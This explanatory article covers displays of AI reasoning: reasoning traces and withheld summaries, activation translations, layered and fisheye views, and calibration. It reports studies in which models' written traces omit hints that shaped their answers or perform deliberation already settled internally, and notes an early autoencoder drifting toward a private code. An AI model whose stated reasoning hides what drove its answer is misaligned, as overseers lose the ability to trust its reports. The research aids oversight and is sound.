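# Presenting AI reasoning to people: layered detail, zoomable views and displays of translation uncertainty

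## What is shown when an AI system's reasoning is shown

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Many current models also write working text, sometimes thousands of words, before they answer. Developers, auditors and ordinary users have reasons to look at this material, but most of it is unreadable in its raw form. Researchers and companies have built displays to help: summaries with more detail behind a click, maps that a reader can zoom into, charts of a few chosen traits, and plain-English descriptions of the numbers, occasionally marked with how reliable they are. These displays can help people judge the AI correctly, but they can also make people feel well informed without improving their judgment, and it takes experiments to tell which has happened.

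### Activations and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for that token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers from the company that makes Claude, compares activations to neural activity in the brain because they encode what the model is working with, but people can't read it directly.

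A model's activations are hard to read partly because they contain so many numbers. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation, ordinary sizes for a large model, computes 300,000 of these numbers per token and 150 million for a 500-token reply. Even a short list would be hard to read, because most of the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how early researchers studied networks one unit, or "neuron", at a time and found that single units respond to several different kinds of thing. Researchers still disagree about how mixed the units are.

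A direction, which is a particular weighting of all the numbers in an activation, often seems to carry meaning. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the feature "this text is in French" were the direction (0.8, 0.6). How strongly an activation expresses French depends on both of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry in the direction and then added. The activation (3, 1) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0. The activation (−1, 3) scores −0.8 + 1.8 = 1.0, so it expresses French more weakly, even though its second number is larger.

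Models also appear to hold more features than an activation has numbers, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. Because the features overlap, researchers need a tool to separate them, usually a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. The rebuilt activations lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. They also concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature and that in some models not every concept is a direction, so the word "feature" in a display is less precise than it looks.

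### Four kinds of display

An interface with a "show reasoning" button might put any of four things on the screen, and they come from quite different places.

One thing a system may show is its reasoning trace, which researchers also call a "chain of thought". This is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers to expect traces of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so a long one can be the length of a novella.

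Most people never see the full reasoning trace. OpenAI does not return it to the developers who build on its models. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Thinking*, explains that the readable text in a response is a summary written by a different model, and that no setting returns the original. Newer Claude models omit even the summary unless a developer requests it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an encrypted form of the reasoning and an optional summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for its older o3 and o4-mini models, cites safety as the reason for withholding the trace, and Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse. A "thinking" panel built on one of these services therefore generally contains a reasoning summary, a shorter text shown in place of the trace. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve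 the key ideas, but outside readers cannot check them against the original. Full traces are available mainly from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run.

A translation of an activation is a trained model's description of what the activation contains. It is based on the numbers inside the model being studied, not on the text that model writes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two models, one that turns the activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet,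 ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the translation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as the rhyme. The same translation quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. A false or unsupported claim like this is called a confabulation.

Translations are also long, because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, translating the activations from one layer for a 500-token reply would produce 150,000 tokens, so turning activations into words does not by itself make them readable.

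The last possibility is a chart of selected features or traits. A designer picks a few directions, measures how strongly the activations point along each, and draws the result. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interfaces to model internals, describes two such charts for ordinary users. Neural Transparency draws a ring-shaped chart of the safety-relevant traits that a custom chatbot is likely to express, based on its creator's instructions. TalkTuner shows how the model represents the user's demographic attributes and lets the user change that representation. These charts are much quicker to read than a trace or a translation, but much more selective, because a trait the designer left out won't appear however strongly the model expresses it.

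### A trace is not a record of the computation

The reasoning trace is the easiest of these displays to misread, because it looks like a log of how the model reached its answer. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer. The trace influences the answer because the model takes its earlier tokens as input, but it may not mention what decided the answer.

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of this. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint slipped in, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and checked whether the trace mentioned the hint when the model had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The R1 figure is uncertain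 because later reruns found R1 mentioning its hints far more often, and the result depends a good deal on which model judges the traces. Anthropic also notes that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace, and that on harder tasks a model may have to write down its real reasoning.

There is now some evidence for that last suggestion. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict which of four options a model would finally choose. They used another AI model, which saw only the trace so far, to judge whether the trace had settled on an answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could usually predict the final answer near the start, well before the trace revealed it. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence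 at the first step. In the trace, the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the trace gained information at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, a gap remained, but it was smaller than on the general-knowledge questions. Visible changes of course, such as backtracking, were about twice as common in traces where the probe had not been confident throughout. So some of the reconsidering in a trace is genuine, and a reader would want to know which parts.

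The wording turns out to be a poor guide to that. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in a trace by experiment. They cut the trace just before a step and let the model finish from there 50 times, counting how often it arrived at its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included. The difference between the two rates is the step's advantage:

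advantage = P(original answer, with the step) − P(original answer, without it)

One trace on a geometry problem contained two steps that read almost alike, both raising the possibility of an error. The earlier step did not change the probability. The later one identified a sign error in the position of one point and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. When Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the consequential steps from the text, capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. The models that wrote the traces were small, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result points to a difficulty in designing a summary or a collapsed view, which has to keep some steps and drop others.

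### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an archivist asks an AI model when a town's footbridge opened, and the model answers 1907. Next to the answer, the interface shows a translation of one activation: "weighing 1907 against 1911; recalls a newspaper report of the opening". The archivist could be uncertain about three separate things.

Whether the answer is right depends on the facts about the bridge. The archivist finds the year 1911 in the council minutes and knows that the model was wrong.

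Calling a model "unsure" describes the model itself, and can mean that its activations, or its answers over many runs, are divided between alternatives. If the archivist asks the same question 100 times and gets 1907 in 55 runs and 1911 in 45, the model was unsure. If it had answered 1907 all 100 times, it would have been sure, but the answer would still have been wrong.

The translation is correct if its text matches what the model's activation encoded. The part about weighing two dates fits the repeated runs, so it is probably correct. The newspaper report may be a confabulation, since the archivist's question mentioned no newspaper and nobody can look up whether the activation encoded one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues face the same problem with real translations. They can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable, so they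 can test claims about those only indirectly.

If the interface also prints "80%", the number could be the chance that the bridge opened in 1907, the share of the model's internal weight that sits on 1907, or the chance that the translation is accurate. An archivist who mistakes one for another will be misled. For example, a highly reliable translation that reads "certain of 1907" is good evidence about the model but very little evidence about the bridge. The probe that Boppana and colleagues built raises the same problem in a real system. They trained it on the model's eventual choice, so a reading of 90% is a forecast of which answer the model will give. On questions that the model usually gets right, that forecast will often match the truth, which makes the two easy to confuse.

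### Calibration and appropriate reliance

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are correct. If 80 of 100 statements labelled "80%" are true, the labels are calibrated at that level; if only 60 are true, they are overconfident. Each kind of uncertainty needs a separate check, since a probe may be well calibrated about what a model will answer even when the model's answers are often wrong. Well-calibrated labels can also fail to help readers find mistakes. A system that gets 70 of every 100 questions right could print "70%" beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the labels wouldn't show which 30 answers were wrong.

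Appropriate reliance is the behavior of accepting an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Someone who accepts everything makes 80 good decisions and relies too much in the other 20 cases. A more careful reader accepts 74 of the right answers and rejects 14 of the wrong ones, making 88 good decisions. With a persuasive new display, the same reader accepts all 80 right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 80 answers to 98, which would look like a success in a survey that measured only trust, but good decisions fall from 88 to 82.

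A similar worry recurs in the older research on explaining AI decisions. Huang and colleagues read this research as showing that explanations could change people's trust and comprehension, but often had a negligible effect on over-reliance or on how well trust matched the system's real accuracy. They are more hopeful about designs that push the reader to think before accepting an answer.

### Who the readers are

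A chatbot user has to decide, usually within seconds, whether to act on an answer or check it first, and needs to know whether the answer is right. Huang and colleagues report that lay users generally prefer signals of confidence and context to explanations of the model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues nevertheless see a use for internals in a live dashboard that could warn the user when a safety-relevant feature becomes active.

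Professionals often have to justify decisions about other people, so the reason for a decision matters as well as the decision itself. Huang and colleagues describe a recruiter whose AI system marks down a candidate for "limited leadership potential", when the real cause might be a gap in the candidate's career, or a name. The recruiter must decide whether the stated reason caused the low rating. A chart showing that the model represents the candidate's gender is not enough to tell, because a model can represent gender without using it in the recommendation.

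Auditors judge the model itself, for instance whether it is safe to release. They have time to run further tests, so a translation that gets many details wrong may still give them a useful lead. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the translations kept referring to Russian well before the model had written any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a cause and found faulty training data, in which English versions of foreign-language prompts were paired with replies left in the original language. A chatbot user who read the same translations would have had no way to look for the cause. Most existing tools are designed for readers who can investigate further. Only three of the eleven interfaces that Huang and colleagues compare are for lay users.

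## How layered and zoomable displays work

The methods for fitting a long reasoning trace onto a screen are older than language models. In the 1980s, designers used them to fit computer code, legal texts and company directories onto screens as small as 24 lines of 80 characters. They hid part of the material until someone asked for it, or they changed the scale of the view. Most displays of AI reasoning combine the two methods.

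### Hiding detail until someone asks

Progressive disclosure means showing a simple first layer and revealing more when the reader asks for it. For example, a phone camera opens with a shutter button and a flash control, and keeps its manual settings in a "Pro" mode. Chatbots similarly hide their "thinking" under a small triangle. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure* (2026), traces the evidence for the idea to a study of people learning to use a word processor.

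In *Training Wheels in a User Interface*, Carroll and Carrithers (1984) modified a commercial word processor to block the functions that tended to get beginners into trouble. A beginner who chose a blocked item got a message that it was not available. People who used this version learned faster and did better on a comprehension test afterwards than a control group with the full program. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the modified version made impossible. A companion paper, *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, reported more efficient learning in two experiments, one with people who learned by doing and one with people who learned from a book.

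This study is weaker support for a "show reasoning" button than it first appears. The learners could not open the blocked functions, so the study compared a small program with a large one and did not test revealing detail on request. The benefit also came from blocking functions the learners did not need, whereas someone checking an AI model's reasoning may need the detail on the layer below.

Nielsen's advice on what to put in each layer has a similar limit. Nielsen recommends using usage data to choose the most-used features for the first layer, so that people can do about 80% of their tasks without opening another layer. This suits tools because their popular functions change little from day to day. But a faulty step in a reasoning trace is rare and could be anywhere, so designers can't use past clicks to predict where the next one will be.

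Nielsen also applies Hick's law, under which the time people take to choose among n equally likely options grows with log₂(n + 1). Cutting 30 options to 3 reduces the decision from about 5 bits to 2. But this saving depends on the reader stopping at the first layer. Choosing one step from a flat list of 150 takes log₂(151), or about 7.2 bits, while choosing one of 10 phases and then one of its 15 steps takes 3.5 + 4.0 = 7.5 bits. A reader who needs an individual step saves no time choosing it, so any benefit has to come from reading less or from seeing how the parts fit together.

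For AI answers, Nielsen recommends giving the verdict in one short paragraph and putting the reasoning and sources behind clearly labelled controls. An AI agent, which can take actions such as sending emails, should show any action awaiting approval on the first layer and keep its full log one click away. Nielsen's firmest rule is that prices, risks and anything else that could change a decision must never be on a hidden layer. In the same essay, Nielsen also recommends leaving error bars and "confidence caveats" one tap deeper, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. The rule seems the better guide, because a 40% chance that an answer is wrong is a risk to someone about to act on it.

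### Showing more of what is near

Folding away a whole layer is crude, because someone looking at one step usually wants to see the steps around it and have some idea of the rest. Furnas's *Generalized Fisheye Views* (1986) gives a rule for choosing what to keep. The rule was inspired by Steinberg's poster of a New Yorker's view of the United States, which shows midtown Manhattan street by street, New Jersey as a patch of color, and the rest of the country as a few landmarks such as Chicago and the Rocky Mountains.

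Furnas found that people carry similar maps in their heads. In one experiment, participants listed ten US states that a newly arrived immigrant child ought to know. People in both Texas and New Jersey named New York and California. Texans also named Arkansas, while New Jerseyans named Connecticut. They were listing things that were either important or close to home, and Furnas turned this into a formula:

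degree of interest in x, when looking at y = prior importance of x − distance from x to y

The display shows every item whose score reaches a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff shows more items. For material arranged as a tree, Furnas measured the distance between two items as the number of links between them. He defined an item's importance as the negative of its distance from the root, so items closer to the root were more important.

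Take a reasoning trace with 10 phases of 15 steps each, and put the model's answer at the root. When the reader is looking at one of the steps, the scores are:

| Item | Importance | Distance | Degree of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step itself | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| The phase it belongs to | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| The answer | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The 14 other steps in that phase | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| The 9 other phases | −1 | 3 | −4 |
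| The 135 steps in other phases | −2 | 4 | −6 |

With a cutoff of −4, the display shows 26 of the 161 items: the answer, all ten phases and the fifteen steps of the current phase. A folding outline with one section open shows the same items, so most people have used a fisheye view without knowing the name.

Furnas tested fisheye views on 20 people, using a botanical classification that none of them knew. They saw views centered on two places in the classification and had to work out which place came first. With two ordinary 22-line windows they were right 52% of the time, which is about chance. With one ordinary window and one fisheye view they were right 64% of the time, and with two fisheye views 75%. Furnas attributed the improvement to the fisheye views containing the structural information that the task required. The experiment is good evidence that such views help people know where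 they are, but it did not test whether people could judge whether what they read was correct.

The formula could also hide a mistake in a trace, because importance here depends only on position in the tree. All 135 steps in the other phases score −6, including any that contain a mistake. But Furnas let designers set the importance of each item separately. If a step in another phase gets 2 extra points because it strongly affected the answer, its score rises to −4, and it stays on the screen whichever step the reader is looking at.

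Someone must identify which steps deserve the extra points. The rerun test that Du and colleagues used would identify them, but with 50 reruns from each point between steps, a 150-step trace would need about 7,500 reruns. Furnas also warned that importance and distance do not explain everything people want to see. Newspapers mostly ran stories that were either local or important, but their human-interest stories came from anywhere. A display may need extra rules for its task, and an obvious candidate for AI reasoning is to always show suspected errors.

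### Changing the scale

*Pad* (Perlin and Fox, 1993) proposed replacing the computer desktop with one endless flat surface on which every document has a fixed place. Users would move around it and zoom in and out. The paper also introduced semantic zooming, which changes the kind of information shown as well as its size. With ordinary zooming, a page seen from far away is an illegible grey block. With semantic zooming, it shows only its title, then a short summary or outline as the user zooms in, and eventually the full text. The program passes each object its current magnification, and the object's code draws a suitable version.

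Pad also had "portals", movable magnifying glasses that could change how the objects beneath them looked. One kind drew tables as bar charts and left everything else unchanged. A similar lens over a reasoning trace could switch between the text of a step and a reading of the model's activations at the same point, which would make disagreements between the two easier to spot.

In the paper's calendar example, users could write notes at any scale, and the notes faded and then vanished as the user zoomed away from that scale. This is useful for appointments, because the notes for one afternoon don't clutter the view of a month. But in a zoomable display of AI reasoning, a warning attached to a single step of a trace would vanish in the same way as the reader zoomed out. The designer would have to exempt warnings from the fading or repeat them at every scale.

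Zooming in too far causes a different problem, which researchers call "desert fog". The screen shows nothing to help users work out where they are or which way to go. Pad++, a successor to Pad, at least made long moves easier to follow by zooming out until the starting point and the destination were both in view, then zooming in on the destination.

The best-known summary of this period is Shneiderman's slogan "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) printed it ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. The slogan is based on one designer's experience, not an experiment, and Shneiderman called it only a starting point.

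Designers quote the slogan far more often than the other three tasks on Shneiderman's list, but those tasks matter at least as much for checking an AI model. "Relate" means showing connections between items, such as between a number in the answer and the steps that produced it. "History" means recording what users have done so that they can retrace their steps. Shneiderman noted that most prototypes of the time kept no such record. "Extract" means saving a selection for use elsewhere, such as in an auditor's report.

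### Which arrangement works best

Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson (2008) reviewed experiments on these displays in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*, and sorted the designs by how they separate the close-up from the wider view. Overview plus detail shows the two side by side, as in an online map with a small inset in the corner. Zooming shows them one after the other in the same space. Focus plus context, which includes fisheye views, combines them in a single view. Designers can add cues such as highlighting to any of these.

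They concluded that "none of these approaches is ideal". People using an overview spend time and effort switching between two views. People who zoom have to remember what they saw before, although an animation of 0.3 to 1 second helps. Many fisheye displays distort the material, which makes distances hard to judge and moves things just as the user tries to click on them.

The experiment closest to reading a reasoning trace is by Hornbæk and Frøkjær, as described by Cockburn and colleagues. Participants read scientific papers on a screen and then wrote summaries or answered questions. Some had plain text, some had plain text with an overview of small pictures of every page down the side, and others had a fisheye version, which kept the headings and the first and last paragraphs of each section at normal size and shrank the rest until the reader clicked on it. Participants read the fisheye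 version fastest but understood it least. They understood the most with the page overview, but also took longest.

A collapsed reasoning trace is a lot like that fisheye version, so the result is a reason to put a list of phases beside the full text instead of folding the text away. The collapsed trace may even work less well than the fisheye version did, because scientific papers usually have their main points in the opening and closing paragraphs, while a model may make its decisive mistake in the middle of a paragraph of algebra. But many traces are much longer than a paper, and few people will read 15,000 tokens, even with a good list beside them. Fisheye views have also done well with computer code, which has a stricter structure than prose. In one study that Cockburn and colleagues cite, programmers finished their tasks significantly faster with a viewer that hid code automatically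 according to a degree-of-interest formula, and they preferred it to a plain listing.

People may prefer a display that slows them down. Hornbæk, Bederson and Plaisant asked people to find things on a zoomable map, with and without a small overview in the corner. When the map had semantic zooming, so that its labels suited each scale, the overview made people slower. They also remembered the map better without the overview, yet they preferred having it because, they said, it helped them keep their bearings.

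The quality of the labels could decide whether a design worked. Pirolli and colleagues compared the standard Windows file browser with the Hyperbolic Tree, a fisheye display that fits a large hierarchy onto one screen. The Hyperbolic Tree did well when the visible labels strongly suggested what lay further out, and badly when they did not. Researchers call the strength of these hints "information scent". Eye-tracking showed that when the labels were weak, people struggled to search the crowded edges of the display.

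### A ladder for AI reasoning

Applying these ideas to a reasoning model gives six layers of increasing detail: the answer, a summary, the phases of the reasoning, the individual steps, the raw text and the activations. The research tool in *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers the layers from phases to raw text. Few readers need all six layers, which reduces the apparent conflict with Nielsen's advice to stop at two levels. A chatbot user may want only the answer and a summary, while an auditor might start at the phases.

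For most commercial models, the most detailed layer is missing because the companies withhold the raw reasoning trace. A reader who doubts the summary has no fuller text to open. The summary can still have layers of its own, but they will all be versions of a text that the reader cannot check.

The layers are also less continuous than the zoom levels of a map. The summary, phases, steps and raw text all describe the trace at different scales. The activations are a different object, and they can conflict with the raw text, as they did in the probe experiment by Boppana and colleagues. The answer is also distinct from the trace, since a model can reason to one conclusion and then state another. An interface that animates smoothly from the answer down to the activations would hide both breaks, and readers could easily mistake the activations for a more detailed view of the same argument.

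The bottom layer of the display, which holds the translations, is by far the largest. For a 15,000-token trace, translating the activations from just one of the model's layers, at 300 tokens per translation, would produce 4.5 million tokens of text. Readers who go down to the translations therefore need a new set of summaries, which is one reason for interest in translators that work at several scales.

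### How much a reader actually sees

Felder and colleagues mention a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family that writes more than 15,000 tokens on average when it answers maths questions. Suppose a 15,000-token trace has 10 phases, each with 15 steps of 100 tokens, and every phase and step has a 15-token label. A reader scans the 10 phase labels (150 tokens), opens one phase and scans its 15 step labels (225 tokens), then reads two steps in full (200 tokens). They have read 575 tokens, equal to about 4% of the trace's length.

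Suppose that one step, chosen at random, contains an error that the reader would recognise on reading it. If the labels give no hint of the error, the chance that the reader has opened that step is 2 in 150, or 1.3%. This is worse than having no display at all, because the labels take up 375 of the 575 tokens read. Reading 575 tokens of randomly chosen raw text instead would cover five whole steps and give a 3.3% chance of finding the error.

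Better labels change the odds enormously, but it matters which labels are better:

| Labels that point to the error | Chance of reading the faulty step |
|---|---|
| None | 1/10 × 2/15 = 1.3% |
| Step labels only | 1/10 = 10% |
| Phase labels only | 2/15 = 13% |
| Phase and step labels | 100% |

The reader sees 575 tokens in every row. A layered display depends on the cues in its upper layers, because even perfect step labels are of little use to a reader who has opened the wrong phase. A reader who distrusts the phase labels could open all ten phases and scan every step label, but that means reading 2,400 tokens, about four times as many. A misleading label is worse than an empty one, because if the model makes a mistake in a check and the phase label reads "verifies the result", most readers will skip that phase, and the chance of finding the error falls below even 1.3%.

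*Effective View Navigation* (Furnas, 1997) makes the more general point that, for people to get around a large structure, each view has to be small and the route to any item has to be short. A long scrolling list has small views but long routes, since the number of moves from one end to the other grows in proportion to the length of the list. In a balanced tree it grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, which is the mathematical case for layers. People also have to be able to find the short route. Furnas proved that people who go only by the labels in front of them are sure to find the shortest route only if the labels everywhere match what lies beyond them. A label has to work like a motorway sign, which lists distant cities as well as the next exit.

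Furnas also pointed out that an item is findable only if the labels above it contain some trace of it, which he called "residue". For example, the label for phase 7 has to hint at an error in step 97. Furnas considered this hard to achieve in practice, and it is hard in a reasoning trace because a 15-token label has to represent 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

Usually another AI model writes those 15 tokens. That model would have to identify which of the fifteen steps matters, which the AI judges tested by Du and colleagues often could not do from the text. A label-writing model that could reliably spot errors would also make much of the display unnecessary, because it could report the errors directly. A realistic goal is cues that are right more often than chance and do not depend entirely on the wording. A phase label could include a mark where the model reversed its conclusion, or where a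 probe's result conflicts with the text. These marks take up almost no space, and code editors already mark recent changes along the scrollbar in a similar way.

### Free exploration or a set path

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue against relying on people's own exploration to make up for weak labels. An interactive display gives people access to more information, but it cannot guarantee that they will find what they need. The order in which people see explanations also affects how they interpret them. Without some structure, they may become confused or overwhelmed, or develop the "illusion of explanatory depth", the belief that they understand a system in more detail than they do.

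They propose pairing explanations instead, so that each corrects a misreading the other could cause. Suppose an AI system predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A chart of the most influential factors puts cholesterol first, and the patient concludes that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A second explanation gives the smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction: lower blood pressure and more exercise. On its own, this might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters. The patient gets a more accurate picture from seeing both.

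Xuan and colleagues express the value of adding an explanation Y to an explanation X as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. The overlap should be small, or the second explanation wastes the reader's time, but if it is zero the reader may be unable to connect the two. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement. H depends on how much people can absorb, and the paper suggests only rough stand-ins for it, such as the length of an explanation. It also leaves the user tests to future work. Still, the idea carries over to the ladder. A reasoning summary invites people to assume that nothing important is missing, so a good companion would show how much of the trace it covers and which changes of mind it left out.

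A drawback of a set path is that the designer decides in advance which questions are easy to answer. The phases in ReTrace come from a fixed classification that researchers developed for DeepSeek-R1, with separate categories for work such as restating the problem and evaluating possible answers. This suits a reader who wants to follow the model's strategy, but a recruiter who wants to know whether a candidate's name affected a rating would find the relevant remarks scattered across several phases, with no label for them. Readers may not notice the designer's choice, because an orderly set of phases looks like a property of the reasoning itself.

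The older literature suggests a reasonable compromise between the two sides. A display can open with a fixed view that includes the warnings, then let readers search and regroup the steps. Shneiderman noted that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans, but not where it is, may do better with an alphabetical list than a map. The recruiter could likewise search the trace for the candidate's name and ignore the phases. Shneiderman's "history" task also suggests adding a running count, such as "2 of 150 steps opened", so that readers who have seen a small part of a trace do not mistake it for the whole.

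## Tests of how accurate translated activations are

Researchers test translations indirectly, because nobody can check a translation by reading the activation it describes. They rebuild the activation from the text, check the text against what the model had read, or measure whether the text helps predict what the model will do. The results differ a lot from test to test. A translator's text can be good enough to rebuild activations well even when most of the individual claims in it have no support.

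### Training a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model being studied.

The verbaliser, the half that writes, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and at one point in this prompt the researchers replace that list with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets of text. The other half, the reconstructor, receives only those snippets. It is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a final learned step that turns the copy's last activation into a guess at the original.

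Plain copies fail at this because the verbaliser has had no training on activations in that position, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both halves a warm start. They cut ordinary text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. Then they train the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude can't see the activation, so its summaries are educated guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

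After the warm start, the summaries drop out and a score takes over. The verbaliser describes an activation, the reconstructor makes its guess, and training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to close guesses. The reconstructor learns from the same examples. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the aim is to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers. A separate penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start.

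The loss means little by itself, since it depends on how much activations vary. Researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives a loss of 0.8 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the reconstructor did no better than guessing h̄, and a score of 1 means it reproduced the activation exactly. The warm start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's open-weight Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

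The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbaliser drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising, which suggests that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, the researchers reordered the snippets, paraphrased them or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words.

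### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the translations into claims and check each one. Claims about the theme of the text were correct more often than claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text, as this one was. The researchers read translations for themes and give a specific claim more weight if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

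With more training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing fell steadily. In tests with known answers, the translations did become more informative as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied the same training recipe to three smaller open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B). As FVE rose, the share of claims without support in the text also rose. Late in training, that share and the amount of text such claims took up had risen by as much as 11 percentage points.

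Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they measured the rate of verifiably false claims about the text. Lek and colleagues counted both claims that the text contradicts and claims that it doesn't support. If a passage mentions a lawyer and the translation adds that she works in Boston, the translation has invented a detail that the text may not contradict. A verbaliser that became more specific with training could add more such details without contradicting the text more often. The groups also used different models and AI judges, and neither ran a comparison that would separate these possible causes.

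Some further evidence suggests that the growth is real in small models. Lek and colleagues cite *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), which found that claims became less plausible during normal training with Qwen2.5-7B. For the Claude models, the flat rate is the only result available. Nobody has reported that this kind of training makes false claims rarer.

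Lek and colleagues also scored four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted was 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one example from their own Qwen NLA, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the translation had "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The surnames are recognisably garbled versions of the right one, and such errors may survive because a near miss can still help the reconstructor.

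Yet the same translations carry a lot of information. An AI judge given only a translation from one of the released NLAs could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. So a display that summarizes the theme of the whole translation is much more likely to be right than one that quotes a single vivid sentence, which is probably invented.

Lek and colleagues also tried a harder test, using pairs of similar texts that call for opposite answers. If Alice lends Bob a book in one text and Bob lends it to Alice in the other, a translation that mentions only a loan doesn't show who lent it. Without a translation, the judge performed at chance. With the right translation, its average score was equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% late in training. Giving the judge the translation of the *other*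 text misled it, and training made this effect much stronger. Better-trained translations are therefore more persuasive, which helps readers when the translations are correct but can mislead them more if they apply one to the wrong passage.

The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, changes what the reconstructor has to do. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a translation narrows this down to "east or west". The standard reconstructor must still pick one direction. If it picks east, its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. With no translation at all, picking east gives errors of 2, 2, 0 and 4, which also average 2. The translation has halved the possibilities without reducing the average error.

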